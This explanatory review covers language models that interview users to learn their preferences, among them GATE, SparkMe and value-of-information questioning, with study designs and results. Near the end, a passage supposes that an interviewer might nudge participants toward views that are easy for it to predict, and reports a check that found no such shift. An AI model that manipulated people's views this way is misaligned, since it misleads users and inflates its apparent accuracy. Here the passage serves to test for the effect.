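# Language Models That Interview Users to Learn a Task or Preference

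## What is the problem, and what does an interviewing model add?

A language model can learn what a person wants by interviewing them. It asks a question, reads the answer before asking another, and then uses the transcript to decide new cases as that person would. For example, someone who wants a program to recommend news articles might start by typing "I like tennis articles". One person who types this follows the professional circuit, while another wants to improve their serve, and an article that suits one may well bore the other. Even if the person marked a few tennis articles as interesting, the program still could not tell whether they would want a satirical piece about tennis.

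Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used this reader in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* to introduce generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model writes its own questions or examples one at a time, based on the user's earlier answers. The final version (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The reader's problem is an example of what Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, call task ambiguity, where more than one task fits the instructions or examples that the user gave.

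Here, a task is a function f, specific to one user, that maps inputs (articles) to the outputs that user wants (read or skip). Recommending articles to Pat and recommending articles to Avery are therefore two tasks. The specification, s, is whatever the user supplies to convey the task, such as a typed description, a pile of marked articles or an interview transcript. The elicitor is the model or procedure that chooses what to ask. The predictor, written f̂(s), is the model that reads the specification and predicts what the user would want in new cases. GPT-4 was both elicitor and predictor in the GATE experiments, but the definitions allow them to be different models. When a user simply writes a prompt, the elicitor is just a single instruction to describe what they want.

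### Why people specify badly

To write a good description, the tennis reader would have to know which features of an article matter to them. They would easily think of topic, but might overlook length, source and tone. They would then have to weigh those features against each other, for example by deciding whether they prefer a long article on a favourite subject to a short one on a tolerable subject. Finally, they would have to foresee edge cases where a rule gives no clear answer, such as a report on a tennis champion's tax trial, which could count as tennis or finance.

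Li and colleagues observed people leaving things out of their prompts. One participant wrote that a valid email address should end in .com or co.uk, then later accepted one ending in .edu. People who wrote prompts about their reading tastes rated how well they had covered the important points at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but the rating fell to 3.9 after they judged the test articles. On the moral question of when someone may steal a loaf of bread, it fell less, from 5.4 to 4.8. People apparently discover what they left out when they see specific cases, after they have already written the prompt.

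Software engineers had met the same problem decades earlier, when they asked clients what a new system should do. *Issues in Requirements Elicitation* (Christel and Kang, 1992) lists several standard difficulties, including that users understand their own needs incompletely, omit what seems obvious to them, and change their requirements over time. *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation* (Goguen and Linde, 1993) adds that people can do many things they cannot describe, which social scientists call the say-do problem. For example, people struggle to explain how they tie their shoelaces because they teach the knot by showing it.

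Models can guess some of the requirements a prompt leaves out, but not reliably. For *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three applications (explaining code, advising travellers, describing products). They wrote prompts that each stated half of an application's requirements, then checked whether the outputs met the other half. In 41.1% of cases, models from 2024 and early 2025 met an unstated requirement almost every time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The guesses were therefore weakest on corner cases, which are also what people forget to mention. Writing everything down didn't help either, because models followed the stated requirements less well as the prompts grew, with drops of up to 19%.

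Newer models follow long instructions better and presumably guess better too. But Yang and colleagues chose requirements that many developers would share, so a model can learn them in training, whereas it can't learn there whether a particular reader plays tennis. Li and colleagues picked their three domains (news articles, the loaf of bread, email addresses) because none has a single correct behaviour for a model to learn in advance, and they checked that people did differ. The participants' yes-or-no answers to a test question had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, roughly that of a 77-to-23 split, where 0 would mean that everyone agreed and 1 would mean an even split. A better model can remove the need for an interview when everybody wants the same thing, but it still has to ask when people differ.

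### Four ways to convey a task

Li and colleagues sort the methods along two axes. A passive method takes the whole specification at once, while an interactive method lets each query depend on earlier answers. An example-based method only lets the user mark examples, while a free-form method also accepts instructions, explanations and anything else the user can put into words.

| | Example-based | Free-form |
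|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | Supervised learning | Prompting |
| **Interactive** | Pool-based active learning | GATE |

Under supervised learning, the tennis reader labels a batch of articles and an algorithm fits a model to these examples. If the batch contains no tennis satire, the model learns nothing about it. Pool-based active learning uses the reader's effort more efficiently, because an algorithm picks, from a fixed collection, the article whose label should be most informative. However, it can still only request labels for articles in that collection, and a "no" doesn't include the reader's reason.

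Prompting lets the reader give the reason in half a sentence, but it doesn't help them remember everything they should mention. Li and colleagues describe an imaginary reader whose prompt praises science and dismisses finance but doesn't mention tennis. In the interview, a question about hobbies leads the reader to mention tennis, and the predictor then correctly recommends an article about Serena Williams's serve.

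The methods do not fit the grid neatly. In one form of GATE, the model invents an edge case for the user to accept or reject, which looks a lot like labelling. Unlike in pool-based active learning, the model writes the example to fit the conversation so far, and the user can answer with a sentence instead of a click.

Li and colleagues also wrote that no existing method combined free-form answers with interaction. That was a fair claim about machine learning, but human interviewers had combined the two for decades.

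### Interviewers, statisticians and pools of examples

The requirements analyst, who asks a client what the software should do, is the closest precedent for the interviewing model. Goguen and Linde explain why a fixed questionnaire is a poor substitute for this kind of interview. They reprint a survey transcript in which an interviewer asks a Jehovah's Witness to choose between Republican, Democrat and Independent. The respondent says "As a person", and the interviewer, who is trained not to discuss what the question means, reads out the options again. In an open-ended interview, the analyst could have followed up. Still, Goguen and Linde doubt that any interview can elicit knowledge that people use but can't put into words, such as how to tie a shoelace, and they would rather watch people at work.

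The evidence on human interviews is encouraging but thin. In *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) reviewed the empirical studies and found interviews among the most effective techniques, ahead of card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud. They favoured structured interviews, which is in some tension with Goguen and Linde's case for letting the conversation wander. Analyst experience did not seem to matter. Few of the underlying studies had been replicated, and Davis and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Analysts are also paid by the hour, which makes them too expensive for learning a single reader's taste in news.

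Statisticians worked on a different part of the problem, which was how to choose the question to ask. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces the subject from the agricultural trials of Ronald Fisher and his collaborators, through Abraham Wald's formal definition of a design's efficiency in 1943, to Dennis Lindley's 1956 paper. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* sets out Lindley's proposal, which was to choose experiments that maximise information. For each possible experiment, the experimenter lists the possible results, works out how much uncertainty each would leave, and takes the average. The experimenter then runs the experiment with the lowest average.

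The same rule can choose a question for the tennis reader. If "follows the circuit" and "wants a better serve" are the only possibilities and are equally likely, a question that fully distinguishes them has an information gain of one bit. Asking whether the reader owns a television has an information gain near zero.

Huan and colleagues distinguish fixed designs, which set every measurement in advance, from sequential designs, in which earlier results shape later measurements. An interview is a sequential design. Experimental design theory was not applied to conversations because it also requires a statistical model that gives the probability of every possible answer under every possible state of the world. An experimenter can write down such a model for a chemical reaction, but nobody could write one for everything a person might say about their hobbies.

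Machine learning took up the idea as active learning, which statisticians sometimes call optimal experimental design (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*). An early example is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale (1994) tested on Associated Press headlines in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. Some of the categories they wanted to classify covered fewer than one headline in a thousand, so a random sample of 500 would often contain no positive examples. They fitted a classifier starting from three positive examples, then labeled the four headlines with the least certain classifications and refitted it. They did this 249 times, using 999 labels in each run. The method needed as little as one five-hundredth of the labels otherwise required to reach a given quality.

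Instead of choosing examples from a pool, a learner could make up the most useful one. Settles traces this idea to work by Dana Angluin in 1988, and describes a 1992 experiment in which Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried it with human labellers. Their program generated images of handwritten characters, but many were hybrids that labellers couldn't recognize as any character. Lewis and Gale expected worse from text, and wrote that an artificial text would probably be "uninterpretable by a human teacher". Active learning researchers mostly went back to real examples, which labellers could understand.

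Language models removed that obstacle because they can write an article summary, an email address or a moral dilemma for a person to judge, and can make some sense of whatever the person replies. These abilities are most of what GATE adds to the older fields. The aim of asking the most informative question next comes from Lindley, but the original version of GATE only instructs the model to do this, without calculating how informative a question would be.

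### What makes one specification better than another

A specification should be cheap for the user to produce and should leave the predictor agreeing with the user. Li and colleagues combine the two aims in one quantity, to be as small as possible on average over users:

α·C(s) + β·A(f, f̂(s))

C(s) is the effort the user spends on the specification, for instance the number of words they type. A(f, f̂(s)) is the disagreement between the user's judgments and the predictor's, averaged over new inputs. For yes-or-no judgments, this is the share of cases on which the two differ. The weights α and β set how much each kind of loss matters.

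Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tennis reader can either write a 150-word prompt, after which the predictor gets 30% of articles wrong, or type 90 words of answers in an interview, after which it gets 22% wrong. With α at 0.001 per word and β at 1, the prompt scores 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 and the interview scores 0.09 + 0.22 = 0.31, which is better because lower. At these weights, one percentage point of disagreement is worth ten words of typing, and the interview would stay ahead until the answers reached 230 words. A different C could change the result, because counting typed words leaves out the effort of reading the questions, which only the person in the interview has to do.

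The published GATE experiments do not optimise this quantity or set values for α and β. Li and colleagues gave every participant up to five minutes, whatever the method, and compared how well the predictor then agreed with the participants. The results can therefore show which method leads to better predictions within that limit, but not when an interviewer should stop.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method for deciding which question to ask and when to stop asking. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want and estimates how good its best action would be if it acted now. For each candidate question, it then considers the possible answers, revises the probabilities under each, and estimates how good its best action would be on average after asking. The question's net value is this improvement minus a fixed penalty for each question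 asked. The model asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the circuit and the serve are equally likely, and that a suitable article is worth 1 and an unsuitable one 0. Acting now is worth 0.5 on average and asking first is worth 1, so the question is worth asking if the burden of asking it is below 0.5 on the same scale. If the model were already 95% sure, the same question would add only 0.05. The value of a question also depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues made a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times a correct guess in an animal guessing game, which justifies more questions for the same uncertainty. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. To keep the sum over answers finite, however, they restricted the model to yes-or-no and multiple-choice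 questions, which excludes the free-form answers that distinguish GATE.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask valuable questions in ordinary language instead of computing each question's value. They removed details from full descriptions of images, had the model question a simulated user who knew the whole description, and rewarded it for the share of missing details it recovered. In a study with 76 people, the trained model produced closer matches to a target image with fewer questions. The training limits the number of answers, but it does not have the model weigh the user's effort against accuracy.

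## How does a language model conduct the interview?

In its simplest form, the interview is a short program that calls a language model once per question. Each time, the program sends the model a prompt containing a description of what to find out, the transcript so far, and an instruction to write the next question. The user types an answer, and the program adds the question and answer to the transcript before calling the model again. The model retains nothing between calls, so the transcript is its only source of information about the user.

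In Li and colleagues' interviews, the program stopped asking questions after five minutes, and the participant could then send one last answer. Interviews with simulated users (language models told to answer as a described person) ended after five turns instead, because typing time is meaningless for them. Human participants could write as much or as little as they liked, and could skip a question that was too broad or made them uncomfortable. They couldn't ask questions of their own, because the program had no way to reply.

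The predictor then reads the whole transcript with one new case at a time, such as an article's source, title and short description, and writes a probability between 0 and 1 that the user would say yes. The model isn't retrained during this process, so everything it has learned about the user is in the transcript's text. Another model could read that text just as well, and Li and colleagues later gave the transcripts that GPT-4 had collected to its successor, GPT-4o.

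They asked for a probability because GPT-4 tended to give the same answer for every test case when they asked it for a plain yes or no in pilot runs. With probabilities, they could score each prediction by p(correct), the probability that the predictor gives to the user's actual answer. If the predictor gives a 0.8 probability of yes, p(correct) is 0.8 when the user says yes and 0.2 when the user says no.

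### From the first question to a prediction

In the example from Li and colleagues, the imaginary reader who left tennis out of their prompt answers four interview questions. The predictor then judges three articles: a New York Times piece on the future of AI, a CBS Sports piece on basketball trends, and an ESPN piece on Serena Williams's serve.

The model first asks for one topic the reader likes and one they don't. The reader likes science and dislikes finance, which suggests they would like the AI article but doesn't help predict their interest in the other two. The model then asks about the reader's hobbies and whether they enjoy articles about them. The reader plays tennis and reads a lot about it. This makes them likely to enjoy the serve article, and probably more likely to enjoy the basketball article too, since people who follow one sport often follow others.

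The model checks this in its third question by asking whether the reader likes other sports. This is an adaptive follow-up, a question the model writes in response to what the reader has just said. The reader can't think of any, so an interest in basketball becomes unlikely. The model then changes the subject and asks where the reader gets their news. They subscribe to Scientific American and read the New York Times, which is a little more evidence for the AI article. The predictor now has grounds to recommend the first and third articles and skip the second.

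The model still doesn't know whether this reader follows professional tennis or only wants a better serve. One more question about tennis would have settled that, but it would have left less time for the reader's other interests. Li and colleagues' instructions for the news task favour asking about those other interests.

### What the instructions are for

The one-paragraph prompt for writing questions mainly instructs GPT-4 to generate the question whose answer "will reveal the most about the desired behavior" beyond what the model has already asked. GPT-4 does not calculate how informative a question would be, so the quality of its questions depends on its judgment.

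On its own, that instruction would favour very broad questions. A full answer to "Tell me everything you like and dislike" would reveal the most, but giving one would amount to writing the prompt that the interview was supposed to replace. Li and colleagues therefore add that the question should be "bite-sized" and should not ask for too much at once. GPT-4 followed this loosely. One of its yes-or-no questions about email addresses covered subdomains, plus signs and underscores together, and its open-ended questions often asked both what the user did and why.

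Another sentence instructs the model to address different aspects from those in earlier questions. This makes the model less likely to reword a question the user has already answered, which would waste much of a five-minute interview. The prompt also instructs the model to avoid unexplained jargon and use wording that non-experts can understand. That matters most for email addresses, whose parts have technical names. Li and colleagues explained some of these names to participants beforehand, including "subdomain" and "top-level domain".

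Only the news task includes instructions to favor breadth over depth and not to assume that any answer is complete. The test articles came from many newspapers and magazines, so an interview entirely about tennis would give the predictor little basis for judging most of them. A reader who can't think of another sport may also have forgotten about cycling. The bread and email tasks each concern one narrow question, so breadth was less necessary.

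The prompt ends with an instruction to output only the question, because the program shows the model's output directly to the user.

### Three forms of question

Li and colleagues tested three versions of the interview, which differ in the kind of question the model writes. In the first, called generative active learning, the model invents edge cases for the user to judge. Its prompt includes a sample case and a fixed format to copy. In one published transcript, GPT-4 made up an article about yoga and mental health, along with the website it appeared on, and the participant said no. In another, it asked whether someone who is out of work may steal bread for their family from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss. The participant probably had no problem with stealing to feed a family, but would object to stealing to get back at the corporation. The question didn't mention revenge,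 but the concrete case seems to have brought it to mind.

The second version uses yes-or-no questions, which can cover a whole category at once. GPT-4 asked one participant whether they enjoyed articles about health and wellness. Their answer, "not really", gives the predictor information about many more articles than if they had rejected a single article on yoga. But on the ethics of stealing bread, the yes-or-no questions looked much like edge cases. One asked whether stealing is ethical if you can afford the bread but the store is closed, and the participant said no, because it would damage the store.

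In the third version, the model asks open-ended questions. When asked which online communities they took part in and why, one participant said they used Reddit to fine-tune what they saw and disliked generic feeds. GPT-4 then asked which Reddit forums they visited. On the topic of stealing bread, it asked how hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing. The participant replied that stealing is wrong, but that stealing bread to survive isn't immoral.

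An answer like that gives the predictor a principle, which it then has to apply to 28 scenarios. For example, it has to determine whether a theft counts as survival if the thief will be hungry only tomorrow. Asking the user about an edge case can settle one such point but leaves the others open. The best form of question depends on the task, as the results in a later section show.

In all three versions, the format restricts the model's question but not the user's answer. When GPT-4 asked a yes-or-no question about several features of email addresses at once, the participant answered that subdomains and underscores were allowed but plus signs were not. A simple "yes" or "no" would have left out most of that answer.

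### Why the conversation is not free

In early experiments, Li and colleagues let participants converse with the model without any of these restrictions. The model sometimes repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the user's latest remark and lost track of the task. Limiting the model to one type of question reduced these problems. The program also restates the task and the instruction every time it prompts the model for a question, which probably helped too.

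This comes from a footnote that gives no figures and concerns models from 2023, which were much worse at long conversations than current ones. Still, it points to a weakness in the design. A single call has to decide both what the interview still needs and how to ask for it naturally, and the user's last answer is the most prominent thing in the prompt. Even with fixed question forms, a weaker model could get stuck on one topic. The more structured interviewers of 2026 therefore separate planning from asking and keep a written record of what the user has already covered.

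### SparkMe

*SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) presents an interviewer of this kind built for qualitative research, in which a researcher brings a list of topics and wants answers on all of them, as well as anything important that the list left out. The paper's list had 10 topics and 48 subtopics about how AI was changing people's jobs. A SparkMe interview produces a set of notes for the researcher rather than a predictor.

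SparkMe divides the work among three agents, each a language model with its own prompt, that share an agenda. After every answer, the AgendaManager adds notes under the relevant subtopic and decides whether the person has said enough about it. For a subtopic about an experience, for example, it checks whether the notes contain the situation, task, action and result. The InterviewerAgent reads the agenda and writes the next question, which can go deeper into the current subtopic, follow up on something unexpected, or move on. It ends the interview when the agenda has no open subtopics.

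The third agent, the ExplorationPlanner, runs in the background every two turns, so that the user doesn't have to wait for it. It imagines several ways in which the conversation could continue and estimates the gain in utility from each:

gain = α·(planned subtopics newly covered) + γ·(unplanned subtopics newly covered) − β·(questions asked)

The weights α, γ and β reflect how much the researcher cares about each term, and all three are set to 1 during planning. Raising γ makes the interview more exploratory, while raising α keeps it closer to the list.

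Suppose a lawyer mentions that an AI system once invented something false, and that the error exposed a gap in the lawyer's own research. The interviewer could move on to the next subtopic or ask more about errors as a source of ideas. The planner generates possible continuations of three questions each, with predicted answers from the lawyer. Asking about errors scores higher because it opens up a subtopic the researcher hadn't thought of. The planner adds this subtopic to the agenda, and the InterviewerAgent asks how the lawyer uses AI to stress-test an argument. In a test conversation of this sort, the simulated lawyer's actual answers mentioned different tools from the predicted ones but stayed on the same theme. The predictions were still good enough, because the planner only has to rank the directions.

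SparkMe's method resembles the value-of-information rule of Dong and colleagues, but it also works with open-ended questions. Its estimate is rougher because it simulates only a few of the possible answers, whereas their rule has to consider every one. Anugraha and colleagues found that simulating longer conversations didn't improve the results and mostly added noise, since a subtopic usually took only one or two questions.

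### How well does SparkMe interview?

Anugraha and colleagues first compared SparkMe with four earlier interviewers, using 200 simulated users based on real workers' survey responses. LLM-Roleplay goes through the list in order, and Interview-GPT is a single model with a prompt full of interviewing advice. StorySage and MimiTalk divide the work among several agents, as SparkMe does, but they don't simulate future turns. The table shows each system's average coverage of the planned subtopics, where 1 is complete, and its highest average utility. Each cell gives two figures, the first for the interviewer running on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and the second for GPT-4.1-mini.

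| Interviewer | Coverage (Qwen3 / GPT-4.1-mini) | Peak utility (Qwen3 / GPT-4.1-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| SparkMe | 0.977 / 0.977 | 1.017 / 0.943 |
| MimiTalk | 0.903 / 0.992 | 0.882 / 0.870 |
| Interview-GPT | 0.930 / 0.995 | 0.807 / 0.744 |
| LLM-Roleplay | 0.894 / 0.988 | 0.636 / 0.630 |
| StorySage | 0.643 / 0.918 | 0.656 / 0.806 |

SparkMe had the best coverage with Qwen3, and needed at most 38 turns to reach it. But with GPT-4.1-mini, three of the four older systems covered slightly more than SparkMe. Apparently, a good enough model can cover a list of 48 subtopics without an elaborate design. SparkMe still had the highest utility, a score that is also higher for shorter interviews and counts an unplanned subtopic twice as much as a planned one.

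That lead depends on how one counts unplanned subtopics. By Anugraha and colleagues' measure, none of the four older systems covered any in the main comparison. But the judge, a language model, used the same definition of an unplanned subtopic that SparkMe uses to find them, so the measure is likely to favour SparkMe and the zeros probably exaggerate the difference. A test of SparkMe without its planner is more convincing because it compares the system with itself. The full system covered more unplanned subtopics, but the version without the planner got through the researcher's list faster.

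Anugraha and colleagues then recruited 70 workers from seven professions. Half talked to SparkMe and half to MimiTalk, for up to 45 minutes. On five-point scales, the workers rated SparkMe higher for coverage (4.37 against 3.14), depth (4.06 against 3.09) and adapting to their answers (4.09 against 3.49). Ratings for clarity and comfort were about equal. People in the same professions read the unplanned findings from SparkMe's interviews and rated them relevant (4.14) but not very surprising (2.62).

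Five researchers with experience in qualitative or user research also read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred SparkMe's follow-ups, rating its probing at 3.85 against 2.70, although they agreed poorly on the exact scores. Some complained that SparkMe's questions could be wordy, have several parts, or frame the issue for the participant. MimiTalk's questions were generally shorter and more neutral. So a planner can improve the choice of subject without making the questions shorter or simpler.

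The study did not include human interviewers. It also did not test whether a model could use the interview to predict a worker's choices, which is what matters when the purpose is to learn a task.

### Smaller modules, and a return to prediction

A much smaller model can also conduct an interview if the program divides the work finely enough. Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs*, interviewed 246 people about language models at work. They used Llama 3.2 3B, which they could run locally, so that the answers never went to an outside company. One prompt sets the rules for the whole interview and another produces an easy opening question. After each answer, the program goes through three more steps:

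1. The model rates the participant's expertise, from novice to expert, on the evidence of their answers.
2. It writes a short acknowledgement, a transition and a new question at that level.
3. It compares the new question with all the earlier ones and rewrites it if it asks for the same thing.

The model might ask a novice what information they would avoid sharing with a language model at work, and ask an expert to propose safeguards for a whole organisation and explain how to tell whether they work. The model's final rating of each participant matched the participant's self-rating in 79% of cases, and people with higher ratings got harder questions.

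The third step addresses the repetition that Li and colleagues saw in free conversation. In this step, the model rejected 221 of 3,690 follow-up questions (6%), most of which repeated an earlier question in different words. For instance, it treated a question about "privacy risks" and one about "data-protection problems" as the same. The first rewrite passed in 207 cases. But the same model wrote and checked the questions, and Adeseye and colleagues don't report that people searched separately for repeats it missed, so the true share of repeats could be higher than 6%.

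In *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling*, Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2025) piloted a modular interviewer with 41 participants, who rated the relevance of its questions at 4.41 out of 5. The pilot had no simpler interviewer for comparison, so it is hard to know how much the modules contributed. The researchers warned that the prompts might not work with a different model, and that the small model they used might not retain the beginning of an interview lasting several hours.

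*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) uses interviews to predict what a person would choose, unlike SparkMe and the interviewer described above. The researchers interviewed 30 people in their twenties about their taste in images, then predicted how each would rate particular photographs. An Interviewer agent asked 35 questions: 15 about what the person liked in images, 10 about their emotional and physical reactions, and 10 about their tastes in general. An Analyzer agent summarised the answers, formed hypotheses about the person's taste and listed points to pursue. Both agents worked from a shared record. The Interviewer also took account of how many questions remained so that it could cover each theme.

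To make predictions, this system gives a language model the Analyzer's notes, a closing summary, and photographs that the person has already rated, whereas GATE uses the raw transcript. The language model proposes features that might matter to this person, and a second model scores every photograph on each feature. A statistical model then combines these scores with the output of an image-recognition network trained on the same person's ratings.

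On a scale from 1 to 5, the network alone was off by 0.561 points on average and the full system by 0.549. When Abe and colleagues removed the interview and kept everything else, the error was 0.552, so the interview's 35 questions improved the predictions by only 0.003 points. They still conclude that the interview plays a crucial role, because only the version with it beat the network by a statistically significant margin. One likely reason the improvement was so small is that the system already had 255 of the person's ratings to learn from. GATE's predictor has no such ratings, so it depends much more on what the user says.

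## Does an interview teach the model more than a prompt or labelled examples?

Li and colleagues tested this with 388 people. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their plans for running and analysing it in advance. Each participant spent up to five minutes conveying one task by one method, then judged a fixed set of test cases. GPT-4 (June 2023 version) conducted the interviews. For every method, it also predicted each participant's judgments from what they had supplied.

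Most participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For the email task, Li and colleagues also recruited from computer science programmes at US universities. The table shows how many people used each method.

| Method | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling random examples | 30 | – | – |
| Pool-based active learning | 31 | – | – |
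| User-written prompt | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Interview with edge cases | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Interview with yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Interview with open-ended questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |

In the article test, participants said whether they would like to read each of 16 pieces from popular newspapers and magazines. The bread test had 28 situations, which Li and colleagues wrote with several moral philosophies in mind, from utilitarianism to animal welfare. In the email test, participants decided whether each of 54 strings looked like a reasonably well-formed address. The strings covered fine points of the official standard, such as special characters and length limits, but Li and colleagues wanted people's intuitions rather than the official rules.

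Everyone judged every case in their domain, so the scores are comparable across participants. This required short tests, and 16 articles give only a rough measure of a person's taste in reading.

### What the interviews had to beat

Prompt writers had up to five minutes to write a paragraph about their preferences. They were encouraged to give as much detail as possible and told that a chatbot would later try to match their judgments. But they never saw its predictions, so they couldn't use them to revise the prompt. In everyday use, people usually look at a model's output and try again, so the experiment compares an interview with only the first draft of a prompt.

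Li and colleagues tested labelled examples only for articles, because they had no existing pool of bread-theft scenarios or email addresses. Some participants labelled articles drawn at random from a Microsoft collection of 160,000 news stories. For the others, a program sorted the pool into 15 clusters of similar articles and drew from each cluster in turn.

Taking turns among the clusters is a mild form of active learning. It guarantees variety but ignores the answers, so a reader who has rejected several finance articles will get another one when the finance cluster comes round again. Uncertainty sampling would have reacted to the answers, but when Li and colleagues compared it with taking turns and random selection on simulated users, they found no significant difference between the three. A better choice of articles might therefore not have helped much. The experiment's evidence on interviews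 and labelled examples comes from only one domain and the 61 people who labelled articles in it.

### A score that rewards speed

The basic measure is p(correct), the probability that the predictor assigns to the participant's actual answer. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the answers without any information about the participant, and a method's gain is the rise in p(correct) above this baseline. They calculated the average gain after each minute, plotted it against time and used the area under the curve as the main score.

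In an invented example, a quick method has gains of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.08 at minutes 0 to 5, while a slow method has gains of 0, 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08. Averaging the gains at the start and end of each minute, then adding the five averages, gives an area of 0.26 for the quick method and 0.13 for the slow one, even though both end with the same gain.

The area under the curve is a sensible score if users are likely to give up after two minutes, but only the end point matters for someone happy to spend all five. Li and colleagues also subtracted the seconds that GPT-4 took to reply, though a real user would have to wait through them. When this left a curve short of five minutes, they extended its last value to the five-minute mark.

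### Ahead on articles and emails, level on bread

For articles, interviews with open-ended questions beat user-written prompts and both kinds of labelled examples. For email addresses, interviews beat prompts. On the ethics of stealing bread, interviews and prompts did about equally well. The best type of question varied between domains. Participants generally found being interviewed no more demanding than writing a prompt.

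To decide which differences were reliable, Li and colleagues compared each form of interview with each baseline using a permutation test, which shuffles the participants between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by as much as the real ones. They called a difference significant if this probability was below 5%. They made 15 such comparisons, nine of them for articles, so even if all the methods were equally good, an average of 0.75 comparisons would appear significant by chance. A single significant result would therefore be weak evidence. The result for articles is stronger because open-ended interviews beat all the baselines there.

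The email result is less impressive than it sounds. For articles and bread, all three forms of interview gave significantly better predictions than no information. For email addresses, only the interviews with edge cases did, and the user-written prompts made the predictions slightly worse than no information, which Li and colleagues say could be noise. So the interviews' lead over prompts came partly from prompts that misled the model. GPT-4 could already recognize an email address, and a participant who wrote too strict a rule probably made its predictions less accurate.

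One possible explanation for the tie on the question of stealing bread is that many people's views fit in a sentence or two, such as that stealing is wrong unless someone is starving, and a prompt can easily hold that. Another is that people's stated principles don't settle the harder cases, however the model collects them. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) found that an hour's interview about a person's life did not help GPT-5 predict their answers to moral dilemmas. Li and colleagues' interviews did improve on having no information, perhaps because they covered the same question as the test.

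In the first version of their paper, from 2023, Li and colleagues also counted how often interviews beat prompts, whether or not the difference was significant. Interviews led in seven of ten settings by area and in six of ten by final p(correct). If the methods were equally good, interviews would lead in about five. The case for interviews therefore rests much more on particular domains and forms of question than on a general advantage.

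### Final scores and rankings

When Li and colleagues compared p(correct) at the end of the five minutes, interviews still generally scored higher, but fewer of the differences were significant. They conclude that interviews reach a high score sooner and then level off, after which more questions may not be worthwhile. So part of the advantage of interviews is that they work faster.

They also tried a different measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For articles, this is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen article the reader wants than to a randomly chosen one they don't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every wanted article ranks above every unwanted one.

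p(correct) can rise while AUROC stays the same. Suppose a reader wants 12 of the 16 articles. A predictor that gives every article a probability of 0.5 has a p(correct) of 0.5. If it then learns only that this reader likes most things, it might give every article 0.75. Its p(correct) is now 0.75 on the 12 wanted articles and 0.25 on the other four, or 0.625 on average. AUROC stays at 0.5 because the predictor still ranks no article above another. Exaggerating the probabilities would also raise p(correct), to 0.75 if every article were given a probability of 1.

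A gain in p(correct) can therefore mean that the model has learned which articles the reader wants or how often they say yes, or just that a long transcript has made its predictions more confident. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the articles. Li and colleagues found broadly the same pattern on this measure, with interviews comparable to the baselines or better. But the gains were smaller, particularly for open-ended questions, and varied more between people, so few differences were clearly significant.

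Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to GPT-4's poor calibration, so a probability of 0.6 might mean yes for one article and no for another. The short tests probably added to the variation, because a reader who wants four out of 16 articles provides only 48 pairs to rank, and one badly misjudged article affects many of them. Either way, the evidence that interviews help a model rank cases for a particular person is weaker than the main result suggests.

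### Other models

Li and colleagues repeated part of the article experiment with Mixtral 8x7B, one of the best open-weight models in February 2024. They collected interview transcripts from Mixtral, interview transcripts from GPT-4, and prompts written by users, then had each model make predictions from all three. (The paper describes Mixtral's questions as open-ended in one place and as yes-or-no in another.) Mixtral did about as well as GPT-4, both as interviewer and as predictor. The result for articles was evidently not specific to GPT-4, although Mixtral was from much the same generation.

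When GPT-4o made the predictions from the existing transcripts and prompts, interviews with open-ended questions still significantly beat every baseline for articles. The bread results hardly changed, and the email results got weaker.

Li and colleagues think careless answers misled GPT-4o more easily than GPT-4. In their example, GPT-4 asked a participant whether an email address should contain at least one period after the @ sign. The participant said no, but later accepted "user@domain.edu". Given the same transcript, GPT-4 correctly predicted that the participant would accept this address, while GPT-4o predicted that they would reject it.

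The participant may not have been careless, however. Someone can say that an address doesn't need a period and still accept one that has a period, but GPT-4o seems to have read "not required" as "not allowed". The question allowed both readings, and a follow-up could have clarified which one the participant meant. A transcript's usefulness therefore depends on how well the next model interprets it, and a newer model won't necessarily interpret it better.

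### Did the interviews change people's answers?

An interviewer could also score well by influencing people. If GPT-4's questions nudged participants towards views that are easy for it to predict, its predictions would improve even if it hadn't learned what they thought before the interview.

Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had pushed everybody's answers in the same direction. For each test question, they compared the share of interviewed participants who answered yes with the share of prompt writers who did. The shares were close, with no sign of a consistent shift, so the interviews probably did not have this effect.

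The check compares group averages, so it would miss subtler effects. If an interview made one person stricter about stealing and another more lenient, the two changes would cancel out. People may also try to be consistent with what they said in the interview. Someone who has just told a chatbot that stealing to survive isn't immoral may feel bound to judge a similar case the same way. Li and colleagues told participants to follow their intuition whenever it conflicted with their earlier answers, but couldn't confirm that they did. Measuring the same person's judgments before and after an interview would be a better test.

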